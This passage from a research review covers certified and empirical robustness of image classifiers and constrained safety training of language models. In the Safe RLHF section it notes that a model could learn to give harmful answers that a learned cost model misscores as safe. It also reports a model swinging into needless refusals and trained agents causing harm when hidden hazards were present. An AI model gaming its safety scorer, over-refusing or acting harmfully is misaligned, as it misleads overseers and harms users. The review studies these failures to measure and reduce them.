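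Timeouts can also make it unclear which network is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier certified 66.0% of images for one network and timed out on 6.6%. For a wider network, it certified 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true figure is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network could be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

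A laboratory can run an 830-machine-hour search once, before it releases a network, but there is no time to run such a search on each image from a camera that produces ten a second.

### Proofs about real numbers and the code that runs

The competition's organizers changed how they judge counterexamples because of rounding errors. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that exceeded the permitted range by less than a small tolerance. If a pixel could be at most 0.5, for instance, a tool might return an image with a value of 0.5000001. A network can be robust up to 0.5 and fragile just beyond it, so the judges could have accepted both a proof of robustness from one tool and a counterexample from another.

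Since 2026, the input must obey the limits exactly. The organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output breaks the property exactly, they penalize any tool that reported a proof. If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that supplied the input still earns full points, but the organizers do not penalize tools that reported a proof. They acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on other software or hardware.

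Even on a single machine, parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order on each run, so a network's output for the same image can vary slightly. Szász and colleagues point out that a verifier with perfect arithmetic would not solve this, because the deployed network would still round. Attack searches have the same limitation unless they run on the deployed code.

Ordinary rounding differences are usually tiny, so they mainly threaten proofs with almost no margin, but an adversary can design a network to exploit them. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) gives the example of a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outsider. The paper recommends that verifiers model the rounding of the deployed code, or that designers use quantized networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

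### How randomized smoothing works

Exact verification requires access to every weight and operation in a network, while randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it works with almost any architecture. The smoothed classifier returns the majority vote of the network's predictions on copies of the input image with Gaussian noise added. The noise's standard deviation, σ, controls how strongly each pixel is altered.

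In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a theorem about how far an attacker can move the image without changing this answer. If the leading label has probability p_a under the noise and the runner-up has p_b, the answer stays the same for every change up to a distance of

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5.

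The theorem holds because moving an image also moves its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds largely overlap if the move is small compared with σ. With two labels, an attacker gains most when the network's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the move. In that case, a move of length δ lowers the leading label's share of the votes from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. The share falls to one half when δ = σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the theorem's radius for two labels.

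These radii are Euclidean distances, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, so they are not comparable with per-pixel limits such as 8/255. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An attacker who spreads a Euclidean distance of 1 evenly over all of them changes each by only about 0.7/255. With the same distance, the attacker could instead change a single value from 0 to its maximum.

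### The price of samples

Nobody can calculate p_a exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates it. It first draws a small sample, typically 100 copies, to pick the label that is probably most common. It then draws a larger, separate sample and counts how often that label appears. From this count it computes a lower limit on p_a, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α. If the limit is above one half, the procedure certifies a radius of σ times Φ⁻¹ of the limit; otherwise it abstains.

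When all n votes agree, the lower limit is α^(1/n), because a label with that probability would win n votes in a row with a chance of exactly α. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this gives:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p_a | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 takes a hundred times the computing and increases the radius by 55%. A radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million copies. Nine unanimous votes are too few to certify any radius, because the lower limit is only 46%.

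In practice, the vote is rarely unanimous, and even a little disagreement shrinks the certified radius considerably. If 1% of 100,000 copies receive another label, the radius falls from 1.91 to about 1.15. Making the network handle noise better can therefore increase the radius more than taking a larger sample.

### Deployment with few samples or none

If a network takes one millisecond per copy, 100,000 copies take 100 seconds and 100 copies take 0.1 seconds. Cullen and colleagues note that the copies do not depend on each other, so a company can shorten the wait by using more processors, though the total computing stays the same. A company whose system must respond quickly has a strong reason to use the smaller sample.

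With 100 copies and the settings above, no image can receive a certified radius above 0.75, however robust the network is. The system's certified accuracy at a radius of 1 would therefore be zero, even if the same network had scored well in a paper that used 100,000 copies. Raising σ to 0.67 would make a radius of 1 possible, but the extra noise would make the images harder to classify.

A system can also return only the majority label, without computing a radius. The usual procedure applies a statistical test to the votes and abstains if the lead is too small. The returned label matches the smoothed classifier's true answer with high probability, but the user doesn't learn how much the input can change without changing that answer.

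Predicting with few votes can also undermine a certificate computed earlier with many, because the theorem applies to the label that would win with unlimited votes. Near the edge of the certified radius, an attack might reduce the correct label's share to 51%. With two labels and 101 votes, a simple majority would then be wrong about 42% of the time. The statistical test would usually prevent the wrong answer, but the attacker would still stop the system from answering.

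The theorem covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it, so it does not apply if the system skips the noise and runs the network once on the original image.

### Smoothing on ImageNet

Ordinary networks classify noisy images badly, so early versions of smoothing required special training. Diffusion denoised smoothing, introduced in 2022, avoids this by using a ready-made diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove most of the noise in one step before a ready-made classifier labels the image. The theorem still applies because the two networks together act as a single classifier.

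The denoised image can differ from the original in ways that mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues therefore searched for noise that led to especially misleading images and trained the classifier on those images (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was 54% with the ready-made classifier, 59% after training on random noise and 64% with their method. Their method reached 74% at a radius of 0.5 and classified 79% of unaltered images correctly.

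These figures come from only 100 images, so the 64% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image, and each copy went through a denoiser with 552 million weights and a classifier with 87 million. At that rate, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take 500 million passes through each network.

Extra computation on each copy does not always help. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that more denoising steps added randomness and lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images. Taking five votes instead of one for each draw of noise raised certified accuracy but further lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

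### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Limiting how sensitive the network can be to changes in its input takes less computation. A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Suppose a network with two classes gives a positive score for one and a negative score for the other. If the score is 0.6 and K is 1, an attacker must move the image by at least 0.6 to reverse the answer. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the version for many classes, which uses the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. With K at 1 and Euclidean distances, the certified radius is this gap divided by √2.

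The network computes these scores anyway, so the certificate takes only one pass, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. It involves no sampling, so an unlucky draw can't make it wrong. Rounding errors can still invalidate it, a problem that *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies.

It is hard to find a small K that is provably correct. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid bound, but often a very loose one. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a K of about a million, which would shrink a radius of 0.6 to less than a millionth. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any stack of them.

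This requirement rules out many standard components. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no simple Lipschitz bound. Convolutions, the filters that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels, are also restricted. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a single-channel filter that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

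The LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Keeping the matrices orthogonal normally takes a lot of computing, so they use a fast approximation at each step and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. This let them train networks with up to 2 billion weights, while earlier Lipschitz networks for ImageNet had fewer than 100 million.

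They trained separate networks for radii of 36/255, or about 0.14, and 1. The table compares the results on ImageNet with those for smoothing.

| Method | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Passes per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 79% | 74% | about 10,000 |
| Smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1 | 79% | 64% | about 10,000 |
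| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

Smoothing is far more accurate, partly because it can use networks already trained on large image collections. LipNeXt's 22.4% is still a large improvement on the 14.2% of an earlier Lipschitz network. Larger networks did better, but the gains were small at the largest sizes, where doubling from 1 to 2 billion weights added 1.3 percentage points at a radius of 1.

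Lipschitz networks are more competitive on small images. Trained with extra synthetic images, LipNeXt classified 92.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 68.6% at a radius of 0.28. The best smoothing method that Hedayatnia and colleagues list for a radius of 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 74.9% and classified 84.3% of unaltered images correctly.

Mangal and colleagues consider Lipschitz methods the most promising way to certify networks. They argue that if images of different classes lie far enough apart, a classifier can in theory be accurate, robust and easy to certify. This shows that such a classifier exists, but not that current training methods can find it. On ImageNet, even the LipNeXt network trained for the smaller radius mislabels 43% of unaltered photographs, so a user could have good reason to reject it although its certificates take almost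 no extra computation.

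## Adversarial training: robustness without a certificate

A user who finds certified networks too inaccurate can still make an ordinary network harder to attack. Adversarial training alters each training image to fool the network, then teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) wrote that practitioners appeared to prefer this method to provable defences because the resulting networks resist attacks better, take no longer to run than ordinary ones, and do equally well under different threat models.

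In adversarial training, researchers first approximated an objective that would have given a guarantee with a search of several steps, and later cut the search to a single step. Training with a single step sometimes destroyed all robustness within one pass through the data.

### A maximum inside a minimum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the same worst-case loss as verified training. In their formulation, an attacker picks the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most, and training adjusts the weights to keep this maximum low. If the maximum is small enough for an image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network. An exact solution would therefore give a guarantee, which was their stated aim.

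They approximated the maximum with PGD, which repeats one small step:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss))

Here δ is the change to the image and α is the step size. The sign determines whether the attack brightens or darkens each pixel, and clipping brings any change larger than ε back to that limit.

PGD can stop at a peak in the loss that is not the highest. Suppose a two-class network has a loss of 0.1 on an unaltered image. PGD climbs to a peak of 0.6, but another peak in the permitted region reaches 2.5. With two classes, a loss above 0.69 means a wrong answer, so the image passes the PGD test even though the network misclassifies it at the higher peak. Training then lowers the peak PGD found and may leave the higher one unchanged. A verifier's upper bound on the loss would be at least 2.5, so training on that bound would tend to lower the higher peak too.

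Mądry and colleagues argued that such hidden peaks are rare. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and compared this with cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest attacks.

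### Counting passes

Each PGD step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to find its gradient. Ten attack steps and the weight update therefore take eleven forward and eleven backward passes per batch of images, compared with one of each in ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a slightly lower figure for the extra computation, nine times that of an ordinary update, probably because an attack step does not need gradients for the weights.

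A single-step attack reduces the count to two forward and two backward passes. "Free" adversarial training, introduced in 2019, needs only one of each because it uses the same backward pass to update both the image and the weights. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports timings that closely match these counts. On one graphics processor, an epoch of CIFAR-10 training took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, 25 with a single step and 13 with the free method, a ratio of about 8 to 2 to 1.

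However, the free method needed 80 passes through the data (17.4 minutes) to reach 45% accuracy under attack, while PGD needed 10 (17.5 minutes) and single-step training needed 15 (6.3 minutes).

### Training with one step

The single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. It is older than PGD training, and researchers had long dismissed it as a way to train robust networks. Wong and colleagues found that it worked if the attack started at a random point in the permitted region instead of at the original image.

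They trained networks for changes of up to 8/255 and tested them with a much stronger attack, 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
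| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues described the single step as equally effective as PGD. That is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry's group had reported for its own network, but with the same modern training schedule, PGD did 4.6 points better than the best single-step version. Most of the time saved came from faster schedules, lower-precision arithmetic and a different network. On the same processor, these changes cut PGD training from an estimated 83 hours with the 2017 code to 69 minutes, and the single step then cut it to 12.

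For small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues could compare the attack's results with those of an exact verifier. At ε = 0.1, the PGD-trained network withstood PGD on 97.7% of test images, and the verifier proved it robust on 96.7%. The figures for single-step training were 97.5% and 96.8%. The attack therefore overstated robustness by about one percentage point, and single-step training, which needs less computation, did as well as PGD training on verified robustness. Exact verification took too long at ε = 0.3 and on larger image sets.

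### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues called the failures in the table catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a case in which a network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd pass through the data, while its accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing with only the single-step attack would have suggested that robustness had doubled.

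FGSM finds the worst permitted change only if the loss is linear throughout the permitted region. Suppose the limit is 8/255 per pixel, and the loss peaks when one pixel has changed by 4/255 but is low again at 8/255. FGSM jumps directly to 8/255, where the network gives the right answer. PGD takes smaller steps and can find the peak in between. Training on FGSM images encourages this kind of curve, because the loss only has to be low at the point FGSM tests. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed network, the harmful changes tended to lie between zero and the limit.

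Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the loss bends near an image by comparing its gradient there with its gradient at a random nearby point. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. This cosine dropped sharply when the network collapsed. The same failure occurred in a network with one convolutional layer, where a single filter could cause it, so the failure doesn't require a large or deep network.

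They also corrected the explanation of why random starts help. Wong and colleagues thought that the network needed to see a variety of changes. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced every PGD change to the full ±ε, accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD. They proposed that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, which keeps the straight-line approximation more accurate. The typical change per pixel after a random start is at most

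√(−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3)

With α = 10/255 and ε = 8/255, this comes to about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should then work about as well as the randomized version, and it did, with 45.4% accuracy under attack compared with 45.6%.

A random start only postpones the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it prevented collapse for perturbations up to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that, in longer training, a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

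The simplest remedy is to test the network on one batch with five PGD steps after each pass and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. This saves a usable network, though a weaker one than PGD training gives. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead switches to PGD for a few batches when a collapse occurs, and the network then recovers.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when gradients at nearby inputs point in different directions. It prevented collapse even at large radii and came close to ten-step PGD. Other methods choose better starting points, for example by reusing perturbations from earlier passes through the data. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several of these methods and concludes that they do not adequately explain the collapse.

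### AutoAttack and RobustBench

PGD can also miss harmful changes, so it is an unreliable test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many failures to PGD's fixed step size and the usual loss function. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A designer could cause this by multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000, which changes none of its answers. When Croce and Hein instead divided a published network's scores by a constant, PGD became much more effective.

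AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of them uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 changes per image and uses only the network's outputs, so it can succeed where gradients are useless. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so researchers can't accidentally test their own defence with a badly tuned attack.

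Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two of them, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, with a fixed perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They excluded classifiers that generally have zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimization problem for each input, because such designs often defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. They also did not measure certified accuracy, arguing that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness.

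These rules make scores comparable but also affect which research gets noticed. Randomized smoothing cannot enter because its votes are random. A network trained for certificates is allowed but earns no credit for the certificates, so a researcher who wants a high rank has no reason to give up accuracy for a proof.

By 2021, AutoAttack dominated evaluations of robustness, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). That paper argues that the attack is unrealistically strong at 8/255, because even a simple detector can recognize almost all the images it produces. Researchers still use AutoAttack as the standard, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

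### Why 75% and 40% are hard to compare

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 networks on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the newest from 2024. The best one classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and has an empirical robust accuracy of 75.3%. SortNet, the best certified network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, classifies 54.8% of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 40.4%.

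Little of this 35-point gap can be attributed to the certificate alone, because the two networks differ in many other ways. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the record-setting network on 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The benchmark by Mao and colleagues allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same architecture for every method. EDAC is a 2023 refinement of PGD training. TAPS and MTL-IBP are certified methods that combine interval bounds with attacks.

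| Images and radius | Training | Unaltered | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.4% | 93.8% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | EDAC | 99.5% | 95.0% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS | 98.6% | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
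| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.0% | 28.5% | 27.7% |

For the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, the true robust accuracy lies between 35.4% and 36.0%, so a perfect verifier could raise the certified score by at most 0.6 points. Loose proofs therefore explain very little of that low score. The network misclassifies 46% of unaltered images, and attacks succeed on another 18%. For the PGD network, the proofs are so loose that the true figure could be anywhere from about 0% to 35.9%.

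Networks trained with PGD also withstand attacks at 8/255 as often as those trained with MTL-IBP. Much of the leaderboard's lead must therefore come from larger networks, extra data and better adversarial training. It is unclear whether certified training would benefit as much from the same resources.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. Bunzel found that the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks were, on average, 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

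At the top of the leaderboard, adversarial training now takes a lot of compute too. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used. Their model predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of the images no longer matched their original label. A certificate at 8/255 for such an image would prove that the network keeps the original label, even though people would reject it.

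### Did certification make networks worse?

In 2022, *Certified defences hurt generalisation* reported that certified defences did worse than empirical ones on accuracy, robustness and fairness. The robustness result is the most damaging, since robustness is the reason to use these defences. The paper suggests that certified defences do worse because certified training replaces many exact constraints with looser ones, and because harmful changes to the input often point in the same direction as the features that distinguish the classes. If they do, a network that ignores those changes would also lose useful information.

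Better tuning and mixed losses have since narrowed the robustness gap. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS has a certified accuracy of 94.0%, slightly above the PGD network's 93.8% accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP matches PGD under attack. But EDAC beats the certified methods in both settings, and MTL-IBP trails PGD by nearly five points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet.

Accuracy on unaltered images still drops, though by less than one point on MNIST. Two networks with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how well they classify images from particular classes, so average accuracy is not enough to judge fairness.

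### Defences that passed the tests and later failed

Mangal and colleagues point out that empirical robust accuracy depends on which attacks are available at the time of the test. Several defences that filter an image before classifying it had passed their designers' own tests. Other researchers later broke them, and their accuracy fell to 0% under AutoAttack in *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022).

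Many such failures involve gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradient that an attack follows but does not remove the images that fool the model. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, partly for this reason, but masking can still defeat it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with an added front end that resisted both PGD and AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. Square Attack could break a single such classifier, but not a group from which the system chose at random. The paper also notes that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of several earlier models, whose accuracy was nearly zero under adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

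PGD-trained networks have a much better record. For the three highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench in 2021, additional attacks lowered the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack by no more than 0.06 percentage points. This is good evidence that the measurements are close to the truth, though a better attack may still exist.

The current record is less certain. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified the network trained by Bartoldson's group, replacing internal values close to their average with the average itself. This raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the change masks gradients, but report that it also helped against attacks that do not use gradients, and that an adaptive attack removed only a small part of the benefit. If a better attack removed all of it, the record would return to the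 original network's 73.7%.

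## Language models: learned costs and partial certificates

Researchers have tried both constrained training and certification on large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both methods need a precise definition of unsafe behaviour. For the Safety Gym robot, unsafe behaviour was a step inside a marked circle, and for an image classifier it was a changed label within a set distance of the original image. No comparable formula exists for a harmful answer, so researchers usually train another network to predict what people would judge harmful.

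### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. A single score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to commit a crime is harmless but unhelpful.

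Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two goals. Their annotators marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that a positive score means "harmful" and a negative one "harmless". The objective they wrote down first was strict:

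maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y the model gives

They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

PPO then trained the language model with a Lagrange multiplier on the average cost.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

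The multiplier explains only part of the improvement, because each round also added new annotations, and the last two added prompts that had exposed failures. A separate experiment replaced the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved results on one goal but worsened them on the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but still not as well as the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. However, a multiplier that has settled is itself a fixed weight, so a finer search might have found a constant that worked as well.

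### A limit on an average of learned scores

In the second and third rounds, d was −3. Suppose the model gives nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +15. The average is −3, so the model satisfies the constraint although one answer in ten is harmful. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If a developer adds more harmless questions to the training set, their low costs bring down the average, and the model can give more harmful answers to other prompts and still satisfy the constraint. The limit also applies to the training prompts, which may differ from what users ask.

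In the last two rounds, the cost model wrongly classified about one in seven test answers as safe or harmful. The annotators agreed on only 66.5% of safety judgments, so some of these answers may have no clear correct label. Training also rewards the language model for low cost scores, which could teach it to give harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. The annotators' figure of 2.45% is therefore much better evidence of safety than the constraint.

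Some later methods set stricter requirements. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts an answer as safe only if its own cost is at most 0, so the tenth answer above would be a violation whatever the other nine scored. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit, and aims to provide one. Such a guarantee can account for the limited number of answers in a sample, but not for a cost model that scores a harmful answer as safe.

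### Simpler objectives

Safe RLHF has to run at least four networks of 7 billion weights during training: the language model, a frozen copy of it, the reward model and the cost model. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, call constrained RLHF "computationally expensive and often unstable". They build instead on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), their version still adjusts a multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes another variant that tries several fixed multiplier values instead.

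SafeDPO goes furthest. Where annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, it reverses the preference, then runs DPO on the resulting dataset. It also adds a margin that pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. *BSO* (2026) describes this margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. The designer can change the margin but no longer sets a limit on harm.

Many projects subtract a fixed penalty from the reward, which someone has to tune. *TherapyGym* (2026) tried four penalties for a therapy chatbot. Without a penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable, so only 0.1 worked. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model swung between unsafe answers and needless refusals when the weights on safety and over-refusal were similar, so training can oscillate with fixed weights as well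 as with multipliers.

Researchers still use the original method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it, including the multiplier, to models that also take images as input, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released.

### Rare harm in agents

Language models now also act as agents that edit files and send messages, and one bad action can do lasting damage. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, tested whether a multiplier helps with such agents. Every request in their SafeTask benchmark is innocent, but in about 12% of episodes a hidden hazard makes it dangerous to act without checking first. In CAPE-Bench, a hidden fact determines whether the agent has permission. Each check slightly reduces the agent's reward.

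They trained agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs a task several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. They then added a multiplier on the rate of harm. Their own method, TAP, gives the worst attempts in each group much more weight. The table shows how often agents caused harm when the hazard was present.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with multiplier | TAP |
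|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | 78.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 71.5% | 27.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAPE-Bench | 50.6% | 98.6% | 67.6% | 25.4% |

On SafeTask, the multiplier's results stayed close to plain GRPO's. Dong and colleagues write that this was true in general, but on CAPE-Bench the multiplier reduced harm considerably for two models and increased it for the third. Every agent trained with a multiplier was more dangerous than before training, though a better-tuned multiplier might have reduced harm more, since all the trained methods used the same settings.

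Larger fixed penalties barely helped either, because GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the eighth causes harm. The harmful attempt then scores −2.65 and the others +0.38, whether the penalty is 10 or 80. TAP changes this weighting but sets no limit on harm, and agents trained with it still caused harm in most of the hazardous SafeTask episodes.

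### What laboratories disclose

OpenAI has published two reward formulas for safety training, and neither contains a multiplier or a cost limit. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe the older one. Joshua Achiam, who had developed Constrained Policy Optimization, is a co-author. The method uses simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the formula adds these to the ordinary reward:

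total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

The researchers fit the weights w beforehand so that good answers outrank bad ones in synthetic examples. They can refit the weights between training runs, but no rule raises them automatically when harmful answers become too common.

Mu and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting new human judgments whenever the safety policy changed, and they needed only 518 hand-labelled answers to tune the grader. The method scored 97.1 out of 100 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety judgments and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. Neither alternative used a cost limit, so the experiment does not show whether a constraint would have done better. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used these rewards since it launched GPT-4,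 including for GPT-4o mini.

For its later o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI reports using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. GPT-5 added a new reward, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define as

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both factors range from 0 to 1, and a severe violation has a safety score of 0. The paper cites Safe RLHF as earlier work but does not use its constraint.

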